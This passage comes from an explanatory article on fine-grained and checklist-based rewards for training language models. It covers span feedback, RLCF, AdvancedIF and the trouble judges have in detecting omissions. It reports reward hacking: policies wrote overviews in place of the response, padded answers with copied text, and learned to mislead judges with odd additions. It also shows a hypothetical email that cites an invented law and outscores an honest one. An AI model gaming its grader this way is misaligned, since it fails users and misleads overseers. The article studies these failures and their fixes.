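| a_t, s_t | The token at position t, and all the text before it |
| P_θ, P_start | The token's probability under the current policy and under the model that training started from |
| β | The weight of the penalty for moving away from the starting model (0.3 in this experiment) |

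The weights were 0.3 for relevance, 0.5 for facts and 0.3 for completeness. Suppose a tenant asks, "How long does my landlord have to return my deposit?" According to the source passages, the limit is 30 days, landlords may deduct the cost of repairs, and most tenancies begin with a deposit. The model answers: "Your landlord has 30 days to return it. Most tenancies begin with a deposit. If he is late, he owes you double." The second sentence is true but irrelevant, the third has no support in the passages, and the answer leaves out the deductions. Suppose the completeness model scores this answer −0.4.

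| Where the reward lands | Relevance | Facts | Completeness | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of sentence 1 | +0.3 | +0.5 | – | +0.80 |
| End of sentence 2 | −0.3 | +0.5 | – | +0.20 |
| Comma in sentence 3 | +0.3 | – | – | +0.30 |
| End of sentence 3 | +0.3 | −0.5 | −0.12 | −0.32 |

The answer's total is 0.98 before the penalty in the formula's last term, which applies to every token. A token that is now twice as likely as it was at the start of training loses 0.3 × log 2, or about 0.21.

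PPO credits each token with the rewards that follow it and gives less weight to more distant ones. With the setting Wu and colleagues chose for this method, a reward counts about 36 percent as much for a token 20 positions earlier as for the token where it is assigned. The words of the unsupported claim therefore receive most of the penalty for it.

In the example, the irrelevant sentence still earns +0.2 because the reward for being true outweighs the penalty for being irrelevant. Since rewards add up over the answer, a policy can increase its total reward by adding true but irrelevant sentences.

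### Results on small models

The clearest evidence that location matters comes from a simpler task, training GPT-2 large to write less toxic text. GPT-2 large is about the size of T5-large, and both are far smaller than current assistants. The reward came from Perspective, a widely used toxicity detector that scores text from 0 to 1. One version of the training rewarded the finished text for low toxicity. The other rewarded each sentence by how much it lowered the toxicity score of the text so far, or penalized it for raising the score. The sentence rewards add up to the toxicity score at the start minus the score at the end, so both versions reward the same overall result. They differ mainly in where in the text the reward is given.

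Wu and colleagues sampled four continuations of each prompt and averaged the score of the most toxic one across prompts. That average fell from 0.192 before training to 0.130 with the single reward and 0.081 with sentence rewards. Sentence rewards also reduced fluency less than the single reward did. But the same detector supplied the rewards and the test scores, so the result shows that the policy learned the detector's standard more efficiently with sentence rewards, not that people would find the text less toxic.

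For the question-answering task, workers compared 200 answers from the fine-grained model with answers from a model trained on overall preferences. The fine-grained answers had fewer faults of all three kinds. On completeness, for instance, they won 19.5 percent of comparisons and lost 9.5 percent, with the rest tied. On overall quality, they won 30.5 percent, lost 24.5 percent and tied 45 percent.

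The fine-grained model won 61 overall comparisons and lost 49, which is weak evidence that people preferred its answers as a whole. If the two models were equally good, chance would produce a gap at least that large roughly three times in ten. The fine-grained model did improve on the qualities it was trained on. The other model was trained directly on overall preferences, so matching it on that measure is still a respectable result.

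Wu and colleagues also compare the accuracy of their reward models. Given two answers, the completeness model identified the more complete one 70.9 percent of the time, while a model trained on overall preferences identified the preferred one only 57.2 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Wu and colleagues take this as evidence that overall quality is more ambiguous than a specific fault.

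However, the two figures measure different tasks. People produced the preference labels by comparing pairs of answers directly, so those labels include their mistakes and differences in taste. A program produced the completeness rankings. It matched each part of a worker's corrected answer to the most similar sentence in the passages, did the same for sampled answers, and ranked the sampled answers by how well their matched sentences overlapped with the worker's. This rule may be easier for a model to learn than human preferences, even if completeness is no easier for people to judge. A fairer test would have people judge the same pairs twice, once for completeness and once overall.

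### How the rewards compete

Wu and colleagues trained further versions of the model, each without one of the three rewards. The scores below come from the reward models.

| Rewards used | Average length | Sub-sentences rated relevant | Sentences rated accurate | Completeness score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 102 | 51.6% | 82.5% | 0.27 |
| No relevance reward | 179 | 24.9% | 77.1% | 0.74 |
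| No factual reward | 78 | 71.6% | 64.0% | −0.18 |
| No completeness reward | 94 | 56.5% | 79.9% | 0.12 |

Without the relevance reward, the policy copied large parts of the source passages. Asked how much it cost to raise the *Costa Concordia*, the cruise ship that ran aground off Italy in 2012, it recounted the accident and the salvage, then gave the total cost of the disaster twice. Under the formula, copying increases the reward because a copied sentence usually passes the factual check and may add missing information, and nothing penalizes it for being irrelevant. The share of accurate sentences fell slightly, but the policy is rewarded for each one, so a much longer answer can still get a higher total reward.

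Without the factual reward, the policy answered the same question directly in one sentence, putting the cost of raising the ship at about $2 billion. This was wrong, because the passages give that figure for the whole disaster, including compensation and scrapping.

Rewarding one part of helpfulness can make another worse, and the balance between the rewards determines how much background the reader gets. When Wu and colleagues raised the weight for relevance from 0.3 to 0.4, the average length of answers to the test questions fell from 99 to 75, and the share of sentences rated accurate fell from 81.6 to 76.0 percent.

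Few people say how much background they want, so the right amount depends partly on implicit intent. The relevance model was weakest at judging background. Wu and colleagues looked at 20 sub-sentences where it disagreed with the human label, and all of them contained background information rather than a direct answer. Unlike the model, the annotators could see a human-written reference answer, and under their instructions, background counted as necessary only if it appeared there.

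### Marks that guide a rewrite

A mark can also serve as an instruction for revising the response. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans*, CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues (2025) asked annotators to highlight what they liked and disliked in answers from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open 8-billion-parameter model from Meta. The questions called for analysis or advice based on a document, such as designing staff training from a restaurant review. For each highlight, annotators ticked reasons from a list drawn up in a pilot study. The reasons include "It's too wordy" and a tone that doesn't fit what the reader expected, so annotators can mark a stiff phrase even if it contains no error.

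The data cover 277 responses, with 1,303 disliked spans and only 145 liked ones. Llama then revised its own responses, correcting one disliked span at a time from left to right. A response with five disliked spans produces a chain of six versions. Each pair of neighbouring versions becomes a training example, with the later version preferred. Because the two differ by one correction, the pair shows fairly precisely what to change.

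CH-Wang and colleagues trained several models on different kinds of pairs, using DPO or a closely related method. Four people then compared the models' answers to 40 new questions. The table shows the results as Elo scores, a type of rating borrowed from chess.

| What each training pair contains | Elo score |
|---|---|
| No training (the original Llama model) | 1383 |
| Two separate responses, ranked by an annotator | 1465 |
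| The original response and the version with its first fault corrected | 1525 |
| The original response and the fully corrected version | 1612 |
| Neighbouring versions in the chain | 1634 |

The model trained on chains scored 169 points higher than the one trained on ranked responses, which on the usual Elo scale means it should win about 73 percent of comparisons between them. However, the margin of error extends down to a gap of only 4 points. The 22-point lead of chains over full rewrites is not statistically significant, so most of the benefit came from training on corrected responses, and splitting the correction into steps added little.

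The experiment also doesn't isolate the value of marking a location, because none of the models learned from rewrites based on a general comment about the whole response. Such a comment might have led to equally good rewrites, in which case the benefit would come from the revision and not the highlights.

Highlighting took annotators little extra time. They spent 455 seconds highlighting two responses and choosing between them, compared with 419 seconds for choosing alone. Both tasks required reading the responses closely.

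Annotators agreed moderately on which response was better, with a kappa of 0.47, but hardly at all on exact spans and reasons. CH-Wang and colleagues don't regard this as a failure, because they hadn't asked annotators to find every fault, and someone who left a phrase unmarked might still agree that it was poor. This explanation is plausible, but they didn't check it with the annotators. If it is right, each annotator's marks are a sample of what that person noticed, and an unmarked passage is not necessarily good.

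### Marks taken from written critiques

A language model can do the marking instead of people. In *Text2Grad*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) had OpenAI's GPT-4o write a critique of each response and quote the phrases that the critique praised or faulted. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to produce the critique and the quotations, and used it as the reward model. Every token in a praised phrase receives a reward of +1, every token in a faulted phrase −1, and all others 0. PPO then trains the policy on these rewards.

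The method did better than ordinary PPO, which uses a single overall score, on all three tasks. With an 8-billion-parameter policy trained on UltraFeedback prompts, it won 34.7 percent of comparisons on AlpacaEval, compared with 32.4 percent for ordinary PPO. It averaged 66.1 percent on four programming tests, compared with 62.5 percent. The results depended heavily on how GPT-4o chose the phrases. When it marked them without first reasoning through the response and writing a critique, the trained policy scored 28.6 on AlpacaEval and 59.2 on programming, worse than ordinary PPO on both. On a summarization task, a version that labelled about 70 percent of all tokens did far worse than one that labelled about 30 percent, partly because many of the extra labels fell on function words.

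Even the better reward model often located faults differently from GPT-4o. In a sample of UltraFeedback responses, GPT-4o marked 812 poor phrases. The reward model marked 528, of which 167 matched exactly. Only 46 percent of the tokens it penalized were ones GPT-4o had marked as poor, and it found only 22 percent of the tokens GPT-4o had marked as poor. The reward model was much more accurate on code, where a bug is usually in a particular line.

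Human reviewers nevertheless approved of 82 percent of the reward model's annotations on UltraFeedback. The two results are compatible because a reviewer may accept a plausible mark even if another annotator would have marked something else. CH-Wang and colleagues suggested much the same about their own annotators. But the policy is trained on the exact tokens, so a mark on the wrong phrase lowers the probability of words that may have been fine.

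Researchers still use span labels. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) describes training coding agents on human feedback that labels each step positive, neutral or negative. A training objective designed for this feedback treats each labelled span as a separate judgment, so the policy learns to avoid bad steps as well as repeat good ones.

### Why omissions have no location

A forwarding address missing from the deposit email could have gone in the opening line, after the request for the money, or under the signature. It has a definite place only in a version that already includes it.

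For omissions, Wu and colleagues instead had workers mark the missing information in the Wikipedia passages. In 31 percent of these marks, the missing information was part of the answer itself, and in the rest it was background. Since the marks were not in the response, they couldn't show which of its tokens to penalize, and the completeness reward had to go to the whole answer. As with an overall score, PPO must then infer which of the earlier words led to the reward. This problem was common in the data, since three quarters of the answers had an omission.

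Methods that require every fault to have a location must attach omissions to text that is present. *Text2Grad* gives an example from a summary of a post about an unpublished novel. The critique is that the summary leaves out the worry that publishers may reject the manuscript. The phrases marked as poor are "first time author" and "finding a good editor", though the critique doesn't describe either as false. Both receive −1, so the policy learns to avoid those words, but the penalty doesn't indicate what should replace them.

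The annotators in the rewriting study faced the same restriction. Their listed reasons for disliking a span include that it "feels generic or incomplete" and that it lacks useful detail. A misplaced mark does less harm there, because Llama receives the reason along with the mark and can add the missing material when it rewrites the passage. The policy then trains on a pair of responses in which only the later version contains that material.

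Models used as judges also often fail to notice omissions. *AbsenceBench* (Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) gave models a poem and a copy with some lines removed, and asked which lines were missing. It scored the answers from 0 to 100, penalizing both missed lines and false alarms. Three models scored about 99.5 at finding lines inserted into a poem, but between 30 and 74 at finding lines removed from one. Putting a placeholder at each gap raised scores considerably. Fu and colleagues suggest that the attention mechanism, by which a model looks up relevant parts of its input, has nothing to look up where text is missing. Those models date from early 2025 or before, but the difficulty has persisted in a more practical setting.

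Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, tested judges on medical notes that AI systems draft from consultations. They took accurate notes and made a flawed copy of each, either by removing one fact or by adding or altering one. The judge read the consultation transcript and scored both versions. Across eight judge setups, success at ranking the flawed note lower ranged from 0.79 to 0.94 for added or altered facts, but only from 0.50 to 0.63 for omissions (0.5 is chance). Rewording the prompt or taking votes among several judgments didn't solve the problem.

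People may not share this weakness. Fox and colleagues cite a separate study in which physicians caught omissions about as often as other errors. The workers who marked QA-Feedback also agreed fairly well on which answers were incomplete, but they could check each answer against the Wikipedia passages and a reference answer.

Marking passages captures some kinds of implicit intent better than others. Like NVIDIA's written comments, marks can record faults that nobody listed beforehand, so they cover unstated wishes that the text violates. They work less well when the text fails to meet an unstated wish because it leaves something out. To notice that the forwarding address is missing, the annotator needs an idea of what a complete email would contain, which they can't get from the email itself.

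Fox and colleagues improved detection by writing that idea down. Their system lists the facts that the transcript establishes, then checks the note for each one, so the judge answers a series of narrow questions instead of an open one about what is missing. It flagged 24.6 percent of the notes with omissions and wrongly flagged 2.7 percent of the complete ones. A single prompt that followed the same procedure caught 36.9 percent and wrongly flagged 6.2 percent. Both methods missed most omissions, even though the transcript contained every fact the judge needed. The deposit email has no transcript, so a similar list would have to come from the tenant's one-sentence request and someone's guess about what else the tenant wanted.

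## How is a checklist made from an instruction and used for training?

A language model can make that guess. In reinforcement learning from checklist feedback (RLCF), a large model writes a checklist for each instruction and grades responses against it, and a smaller model trains on the results. Viswanathan and colleagues introduced the method in 2025 in *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models*. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a 7-billion-parameter assistant from Alibaba, without human annotators. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, a model from the same family about ten times larger, wrote the checklists and graded the responses.

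The instructions came from WildChat, a collection of real conversations between chatbots and users around the world. Viswanathan and colleagues filtered out conversations that were toxic, not in English or longer than two turns. They generated checklists for 130,000 instructions and released them as the WildChecklists dataset.

### Two ways to write the list

The direct method gives the 72B model an instruction and asks it for a checklist. The model may do little more than rephrase the instruction as questions. For the tenant's request, this would produce a list much like the one shown earlier, which adds nothing to what the tenant said.

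In the candidate-based method, Viswanathan and colleagues count as a requirement any aspect of an instruction whose absence makes a response fail. Four Qwen2.5 models, with between 0.5 and 7 billion parameters, answer the instruction, so the answers vary in quality. The 72B model reads these answers, writes a checklist of all the ways they could fail, and gives each item an importance weight from 0 to 100. For example, if the smallest model wrote the deposit email in the landlord's name, the checklist might include "Is the email written from the tenant's point of view?" Few people would think of that question from the instruction alone. Such checklists may or may not also cover what users want but leave unsaid.

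Viswanathan and colleagues want a checklist to be comprehensive (it covers most of what matters), natural (its items follow from the instruction), objective (a judge can verify the answers) and atomic (each item asks about one thing). They stress easy verification because rewarding a bad response often harms training more than failing to reward a good one.

They compared the two methods on InFoBench, a test with 500 instructions. GPT-4o rated the lists for all 500 without knowing which method had produced them, and the researchers rated the lists for 50 of the easier instructions by hand.

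| Rated by, and method | Comprehensive | Natural | Objective | Atomic | Preferred overall (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers, direct | 74.0 | 94.9 | 88.5 | 68.0 | 38.0 |
| Researchers, candidate-based | 82.0 | 93.9 | 91.9 | 90.0 | 56.0 |
| GPT-4o, direct | 69.2 | 88.0 | 88.9 | 98.6 | 40.6 |
| GPT-4o, candidate-based | 64.8 | 85.1 | 89.7 | 99.0 | 51.2 |

Candidate-based lists do better overall in both evaluations, and Viswanathan and colleagues say that the two agree in direction. But on comprehensiveness, the candidate-based method leads by 8 points in the hand ratings and trails by 4.4 points in GPT-4o's.

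Neither evaluation settles the question. If the comprehensiveness scores are percentages of lists that passed, the 8-point lead comes from four lists out of 50. GPT-4o rated ten times as many lists, but its standards seem to differ from the researchers'. It gave both methods about 99 for atomicity, while the researchers gave the direct method 68.

### The universal requirement

In early experiments, policies trained on the checklists sometimes wrote a high-level overview of the response instead of the response itself. For example, a tenant who asks for an email might get "A short, polite email to your landlord that requests the return of your deposit." A lenient judge might accept this because it mentions everything the tenant asked for, even though it isn't an email the tenant can send.

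Viswanathan and colleagues suspected reward hacking and added the same item to every checklist, with the maximum weight of 100. Under this universal requirement, the response must address the request directly, without excessive or off-topic material, and in a tone that suits the context. They took the idea partly from an earlier project, whose developers had a similar problem with a reward model that follows written instructions and solved it by adding three hand-picked instructions in every case.

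The universal requirement is in effect an attribute rating, since it applies the same criteria, relevance and tone, to every request. Users rarely mention these qualities but usually care about them. The requirement is also less atomic than the researchers wanted, because a low score could mean that the response rambles or that it is too stiff. They report no scores for training without it, so we can't tell how much of the method's success comes from this requirement rather than the instruction-specific items.

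### From scores to training pairs

The 7B model answers each instruction twice, using fairly random sampling so that the two responses differ. The 72B model then scores each response on each criterion from 0 to 100. The criteria are yes/no questions, but the scale allows for partial success. A 50, for instance, means the response is usable but has notable flaws.

The judge's score varies from one attempt to the next, so Viswanathan and colleagues sample 25 scores for each criterion and average them. If single scores typically differ from the judge's long-run average by 20 points, the mean of 25 independent scores typically differs from it by only about 4. Averaging doesn't correct an error that the judge makes every time. If the 72B model always wrongly treats the "Deposit Restitution Act" as real, all 25 scores will include that error.

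Language models are bad at some simple checks, such as counting letters, so the 72B model also writes a short Python function for each criterion that a program can check exactly. Viswanathan and colleagues prompt it to write one only for syntax and format, and to decline whenever it is unsure. They score the function's result as 0 or 100 and average it with the judge's score.

For criterion i, let s̄ᵢ be the average of the judge's 25 scores, cᵢ the program's result if there is one, and wᵢ the importance weight. The criterion's score qᵢ and the response's total score S are:

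$$q_i = \begin{cases} \bar{s}_i & \text{without a program} \\ \tfrac{1}{2}(\bar{s}_i + c_i) & \text{with a program} \end{cases} \qquad\qquad S = \frac{\sum_i w_i\, q_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

Suppose the tenant asks for an email of at most 100 words requesting the deposit. Email A is plain and has 85 words. Email B is courteous, has 240 words and cites the invented act. All the numbers here are made up.

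| Criterion | Weight | Email A | Email B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does it ask the landlord to return the deposit? | 100 | 96 | 98 |
| Is it at most 100 words long? | 80 | 90 (judge 80, program 100) | 15 (judge 30, program 0) |
| Is it polite? | 60 | 80 | 95 |
| Universal requirement | 100 | 90 | 50 |
| Weighted average | – | 90.0 | 63.8 |

Email A wins. Viswanathan and colleagues then keep only the 40 percent of pairs that differ most on at least one criterion, because the policy learns little from two similar responses. The emails differ by 75 points on length, so this pair would probably stay.

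Now suppose Email B has only 95 words but still cites the act. If it matches Email A's 90 on length and gets 85 on the universal requirement, its total is 91.8, and it beats the honest email. No item covers whether the law is real. The filter would probably discard this pair because the scores are close, with no criterion differing by more than 15 points, and not because anything had detected that the law was made up.

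The remaining pairs go to DPO, which reduces this quantity for each one:

$$L = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(A \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{start}}(A \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(B \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{start}}(B \mid x)}\right), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

Here A is the response with the higher score, and each fraction compares a response's probability under the current policy with its probability before training. The loss falls as A gains probability relative to B. The formula doesn't include the overall scores, 90.0 and 63.8, or the scores for the separate criteria. The checklist scores determine which email is preferred, but the loss doesn't show that Email B lost mainly on length. The policy has to learn that from many pairs, as it would with an overall preference.

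### Results on five benchmarks

Viswanathan and colleagues tested the trained model on five benchmarks. Three check responses against listed constraints, much as RLCF does in training. *LIFT* (2026), which introduces a newer instruction-following test, describes these three. IFEval has 541 prompts, each with one to three constraints that a program can check. InFoBench breaks its 500 instructions into 2,250 yes/no requirements. FollowBench makes its prompts harder by adding one constraint per level. Its hard satisfaction rate is the share of responses that meet every constraint. The other two benchmarks, AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard, compare whole responses.

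All the trained models in the table learned by DPO from preferences on WildChat prompts. Skywork (27B parameters) and ArmoRM (8B) are specialised reward models. The next two rows use the same 72B model as RLCF. In one, it rates four fixed qualities, as in UltraFeedback. In the other, it gives 25 overall scores using a prompt almost identical to RLCF's.

| What chose the preferred response | IFEval, loose | IFEval, strict | InFoBench | FollowBench, hard | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval | AlpacaEval, corrected for length |
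|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (starting model) | 75.0 | 72.5 | 78.1 | 71.4 | 51.3 | 33.5 | 36.2 |
| Skywork | 75.8 | 68.0 | 82.0 | 69.5 | 55.1 | 44.8 | 41.5 |
| ArmoRM | 73.8 | 70.2 | 83.5 | 70.4 | 50.8 | 37.6 | 38.1 |
| Ratings of four qualities | 71.5 | 69.1 | 80.0 | 72.6 | 52.8 | 33.7 | 38.7 |
| Judge without a checklist | 73.0 | 68.9 | 76.1 | 70.3 | 51.0 | 28.8 | 33.4 |
| Checklist | 77.3 | 72.6 | 84.1 | 75.3 | 54.6 | 36.2 | 37.1 |

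Only training with the checklist improved on the starting model in every column, and some of the gains were small. The score on the strict version of IFEval rose by just 0.1, and Viswanathan and colleagues warn that their models' IFEval scores vary enough for slight differences to be noise. The FollowBench score of 72.6 for ratings of four qualities is probably a misprint, because the five level scores in the same row average 70.1.

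The checklist helped most when a prompt had many constraints. The share of successful responses rose from 54.4 to 61.8 percent at FollowBench's fifth level, but only from 87.4 to 88.6 percent at its first level.

The comparison with the judge that had no checklist is the most informative, because the same model graded the responses in both cases. Training without a checklist lowered the InFoBench score from 78.1 to 76.1 and the AlpacaEval win rate from 33.5 to 28.8, while training with one raised both. RLCF also used checking programs, but these don't explain the gap on FollowBench, where RLCF scored 73.8 without them, compared with 70.3 for training with the judge that had no checklist.

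On AlpacaEval, where a judge compares whole responses, Skywork scored 44.8 and the checklist 36.2. After correction for length, ArmoRM and the ratings of four qualities also beat the checklist. So RLCF was best at meeting written requirements, while reward models were better at producing responses the judge preferred overall. Still, RLCF's gains on constraints didn't come with losses in overall preference, as they might have if the policy had learned only to satisfy lists.

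FollowBench also sorts its constraints by type. Viswanathan and colleagues highlight content constraints, which narrow what an open-ended answer should cover. For example, a question about interest rates might add that the answer should consider inflation. Success on these constraints rose from 60.0 to 66.4 percent with the checklist and fell to 52.8 percent with Skywork. They suggest that checklists train the policy to attend to the whole instruction. That is plausible, but without the checking programs, success with the checklist was only 55.2 percent. Since the programs check only syntax and format, it's hard to see why removing them should lower success on content constraints by 11 points, and part of the difference may be noise.

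The method used to write the lists also affected the trained model. It scored higher with candidate-based lists than with direct lists on FollowBench's hard measure (75.3 vs. 72.8) and on the loose version of IFEval (77.3 vs. 74.3), and about the same on InFoBench. The paper mentions importance weights only in connection with the candidate-based method, so the weights may account for some of its lead.

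The gains were less consistent for Qwen2.5-7B before instruction training. RLCF raised its FollowBench score from 38.8 to 51.7, but training it to imitate WildChat responses raised the score to 55.8. Checklists therefore seem more useful for improving an existing assistant than for creating one. The conference version of *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* also reports improvements for two other assistants, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and OLMo 2 7B Instruct.

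### Why a worse ranker trained a better instruction follower

Checklists did poorly on RewardBench, which tests whether a scoring method can pick the better of two responses. On reasoning, they picked correctly 88.5 percent of the time, compared with 97.3 percent for the reward model ArmoRM and 98.1 percent for Skywork, another reward model. On safety, they scored 71.4 percent, compared with 90.5 and 93.0 percent. They beat ArmoRM only on difficult chat questions, where they scored 80.7 percent, ArmoRM 76.8 and Skywork 89.9.

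Some of this gap comes from the test. The right response to a dangerous request is often a refusal, but a checklist drawn from the request tends to describe what would fulfil it. Viswanathan and colleagues say that RLCF isn't meant to replace safety training. They also wrote the RewardBench lists without looking at any candidate responses, so the test didn't measure the candidate-based lists that trained their best model.

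RewardBench also requires a choice for every pair, whereas training can skip pairs with close scores. In one example, a user asks for a sentence containing the word "dense", and two responses each give a good sentence about a forest. The checklist judge scores them 97.3 and 96.6, while Skywork scores them 33.1 and 8.0. If annotators preferred one of the sentences, the checklist scores would be little help in predicting which. In training, though, the filter would probably drop the pair based on the checklist scores, while Skywork's large gap might train the policy on an arbitrary preference.

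In another example, the checklist does catch the difference between two responses. The instruction is to translate "Hello how are you doing?" into Spanish. One response is a correct translation and the other is a jumble of several languages. The judge gives both 100 without a checklist, but 95.2 and 0 when it answers separate questions about the language and the accuracy of the translation. The checking program passed both, which is a reason for averaging its result with the judge's. Viswanathan and colleagues chose these examples to illustrate their method, so the examples don't show how often such cases occur.

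The kind of mistakes a scorer makes matters as well as their number. Mistakes that favour different kinds of response partly cancel out over thousands of pairs. A reward model that is right more often, but always favours the longer response when it is wrong, trains the policy to write longer responses. Viswanathan and colleagues cite earlier findings that a reward model's accuracy is a poor guide to how well it trains a policy, but they didn't test which of these explanations applies to their results.

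The paradox is also smaller than it looks, because the three methods rank in broadly the same order on AlpacaEval as on RewardBench, with Skywork first, ArmoRM second and checklists third. Both tests measure agreement with an overall preference. Checklists did better mainly on tests that count how many constraints a response meets, which their scores also measure.

### Cost and limits

Grading takes far more computing than training. Grading the WildChat responses with 25 scores per criterion took 92 hours on a machine with eight H100 graphics processors, while training each model took about three hours. Using five scores cut the grading time to 40 hours. The resulting model did about as well on IFEval and InFoBench as the one trained with 25 scores, but its gains on FollowBench were less consistent. Viswanathan and colleagues think a noisy score is usually good enough, and careful averaging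 helps with difficult or ambiguous constraints.

They also list the need for a much larger teacher as a limitation. When they trained the 7B model to imitate the 72B teacher's own answers, its Arena-Hard score fell from 51.3 to 32.6, so knowledge transferred from the teacher doesn't alone explain the gains from RLCF. But the experiment doesn't show that RLCF would work without a stronger judge.

The third limit is that they used only preference training. The policy wrote all its responses before training began, so the judge never graded the kinds of response the policy learned to write during training. In online reinforcement learning, such as PPO or GRPO, the judge grades new responses throughout training. This keeps the feedback relevant to the policy's current responses, but it also gives the policy more chances to find the judge's weaknesses.

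### AdvancedIF and online training

*AdvancedIF* (He, Li and colleagues at Meta, 2025) used checklists in online training with a much larger policy, Llama 4 Maverick. It also introduced a benchmark of 1,645 conversations, for which experts at the data vendor Surge wrote the prompts and checklists.

| Type of conversation | Number | Average criteria |
|---|---|---|
| One request with at least six instructions | 402 | 7.44 |
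| Several turns, with earlier instructions still in force | 736 | 6.08 |
| Standing instructions from a developer (a system prompt) | 507 | 9.81 |

One checklist is for a response about hiking trails in the Ozarks. The judge, OpenAI's o3-mini, checks whether the response recommends five to eight hikes, orders them from shortest to longest, gives each time in hours and minutes, and replaces two trails from the previous turn. A response counts as successful only if it passes every item. GPT-5 had the highest average among the models tested, at 77.9 percent.

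The person who wrote each prompt also wrote its checklist, which other people then reviewed. The checklist writer therefore didn't have to guess what someone else had meant, as InstructGPT's contractors did. But He and colleagues avoided prompts with ambiguous intentions and prompts that tested other abilities, such as factual accuracy. As a result, the benchmark measures stated intent well but hardly measures implicit intent.

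Writing checklists by hand for every training prompt would have taken too long, so He and colleagues used experts' work to train models to write them. Their method, RIFL, has three stages.

They first fine-tuned a copy of Llama 4 Maverick on several thousand expert checklists. They then compared its checklists with experts' checklists for other prompts using the F1 score, which is high only when a generated list includes most of the experts' criteria and few others. Fine-tuning raised the score from 0.639 to 0.790, but the generated lists still differed noticeably from the experts' lists.

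They then trained a second copy as the judge. Experts had judged responses one criterion at a time, recording a verdict and a reason for each. The model learned to imitate these judgments on about 5,000 prompts, then was rewarded for matching the experts' verdicts on about 14,000 more. Its F1 score against human verdicts rose from 0.515 to 0.728, about the same as o3-mini's 0.723.

In the last stage, the policy answered prompts from Surge, and the judge checked each response against a generated list. The response earned 1 if it passed every item and 0 otherwise. Like Viswanathan and colleagues, He and colleagues added fixed items to every list. One requires that the response have no odd additions, such as long self-evaluations, and the other that its last sentence be complete. They added these items because early policies had learned to mislead the judge.

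| Test | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| AdvancedIF, single requests | 60.7 | 66.4 |
| AdvancedIF, several turns | 51.0 | 56.4 |
| AdvancedIF, system prompts | 42.4 | 51.5 |
| AdvancedIF, average | 51.4 | 58.1 |
| MultiChallenge | 37.4 | 40.3 |
| IFEval | 89.9 | 90.0 |

The gain on AdvancedIF shows that RLCF's general approach also works online and with a large model. It is weaker evidence that splitting the judgment helps, because He and colleagues didn't train a comparison model on overall scores. Surge supplied both the training prompts and the benchmark, so the smaller gain on MultiChallenge, an independent test of long conversations that also uses checklists, may be a better guide to how far the improvement carries over. None of the three tests measures whether people prefer the new responses as a whole.

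Researchers can also train directly on the human-written checklists. *Autorubric* (2026) describes a small experiment that used four fifths of the 402 single requests from AdvancedIF for training. Grading by one of Google's Gemini models cost about $12 for 50 training steps. The average score on the training prompts rose from 0.774 to 0.825 by the third pass through the data and then declined.

### Stronger judges and newer models

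*Soft-SVeRL* (Dash, Clavier and colleagues, 2026), a study from the Canadian AI company Cohere, makes the comparison missing from *AdvancedIF*. The researchers trained Cohere's Command R7B online with GRPO, once with checklists and once with a single yes/no verdict on the whole response. They used about 56,000 prompts with constraints like those in IFEval. DeepSeek-R1 wrote the checklists, most of which had five to eight items, and the reward was the fraction of items the judge passed. The table gives the IFEval scores, which started at 73.9.

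| Judge | Trained with checklists | Trained with an overall verdict |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 84.2 | 80.8 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 85.0 | 85.6 |

Checklists had a clear advantage with the smaller judge but none with the larger one, even on a benchmark made up entirely of constraints that can be listed. This fits Dash and colleagues' prediction that splitting the judgment helps most when the judge's overall verdicts are noisy. If the result holds more widely, better judges will make checklists less necessary for stated requirements. But the study covers one policy and one kind of instruction, and its overall verdict was only pass or fail, which gives the policy less information than a score from 0 to 100 would.

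The policy trained with checklists still did slightly better on mathematics problems, which weren't part of the training. With the larger judge, it scored 90.2 on a set of 500 problems, compared with 88.0 for the policy trained with overall verdicts. Dash and colleagues suggest that partial credit gave the policy more to learn from.

They also describe a case where an overall judge may notice something that a list of constraints misses. A user asks for two science fiction books and a particular closing phrase, and the response names *1984* and *Brave New World*. Programs that count the books and look for the phrase would pass the response, but a judge reading all of it might object that these books are usually called political fiction. The objection is debatable, but it concerns what the user asked for.

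The quality of the lists mattered a great deal. Dash and colleagues compared lists from DeepSeek-R1 with lists that Command R7B wrote for itself, and with the true constraints recorded in the data. After 200 training steps with the smaller judge, Command R7B scored 82.4 on IFEval with DeepSeek-R1's lists, 75.1 with its own and 85.9 with the true constraints. With the larger judge, the corresponding scores were 84.0, 81.0 and 86.6. Replacing the self-written lists with DeepSeek-R1's raised the score by more than seven points under the smaller judge, while switching to the larger judge with DeepSeek-R1's lists raised it by less than two. Outside such an experiment, nobody has a record of the true constraints, so errors in the list are harder to detect.

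*Rubrics on Trial* (2026) and *RubricArmor* (2026) also use ordinary requests from WildChat. Each trains three small models online, including the newer Qwen3-4B, with several kinds of generated checklist. Both report that checklist rewards improve the original models and that better ways of writing the checklists improve them further. In *Rubrics on Trial*, direct extraction raised Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct's win rate on AlpacaEval from 17.3 to 24.0, but only from 16.7 to 18.8 after correction for length. Much of the improvement therefore seems to come from longer responses. GPT-4.1 judged the final tests, and a smaller version of it graded responses during training, so the two may share preferences.

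Checklists are now also used for agents that use tools over many steps. *CM2* (2026) describes writing a checklist for each turn of such a task, based on a record of how a model completed it. Writing the checklists costs about 10 cents per record. As in the candidate-based method, the checklist's writer sees an attempt first, but here the writer bases the criteria on that attempt instead of using it to find possible mistakes.

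A fixed list can stop being useful as the policy improves. In *Rubric Curriculum RL*, Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B to write short fiction. With a fixed set of criteria, its win rate against the original model levelled off early, at 55 to 65 percent. When they added a new criterion every 100 steps and gave the newest half the weight, the win rate reached about 75 percent after 1,300 steps, and human readers preferred the trained model's stories 70.5 percent of the time. Their method also compared stories in pairs instead of scoring each one separately, so adding criteria gradually accounts for only part of the difference.

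## How should the parts be combined into one score?

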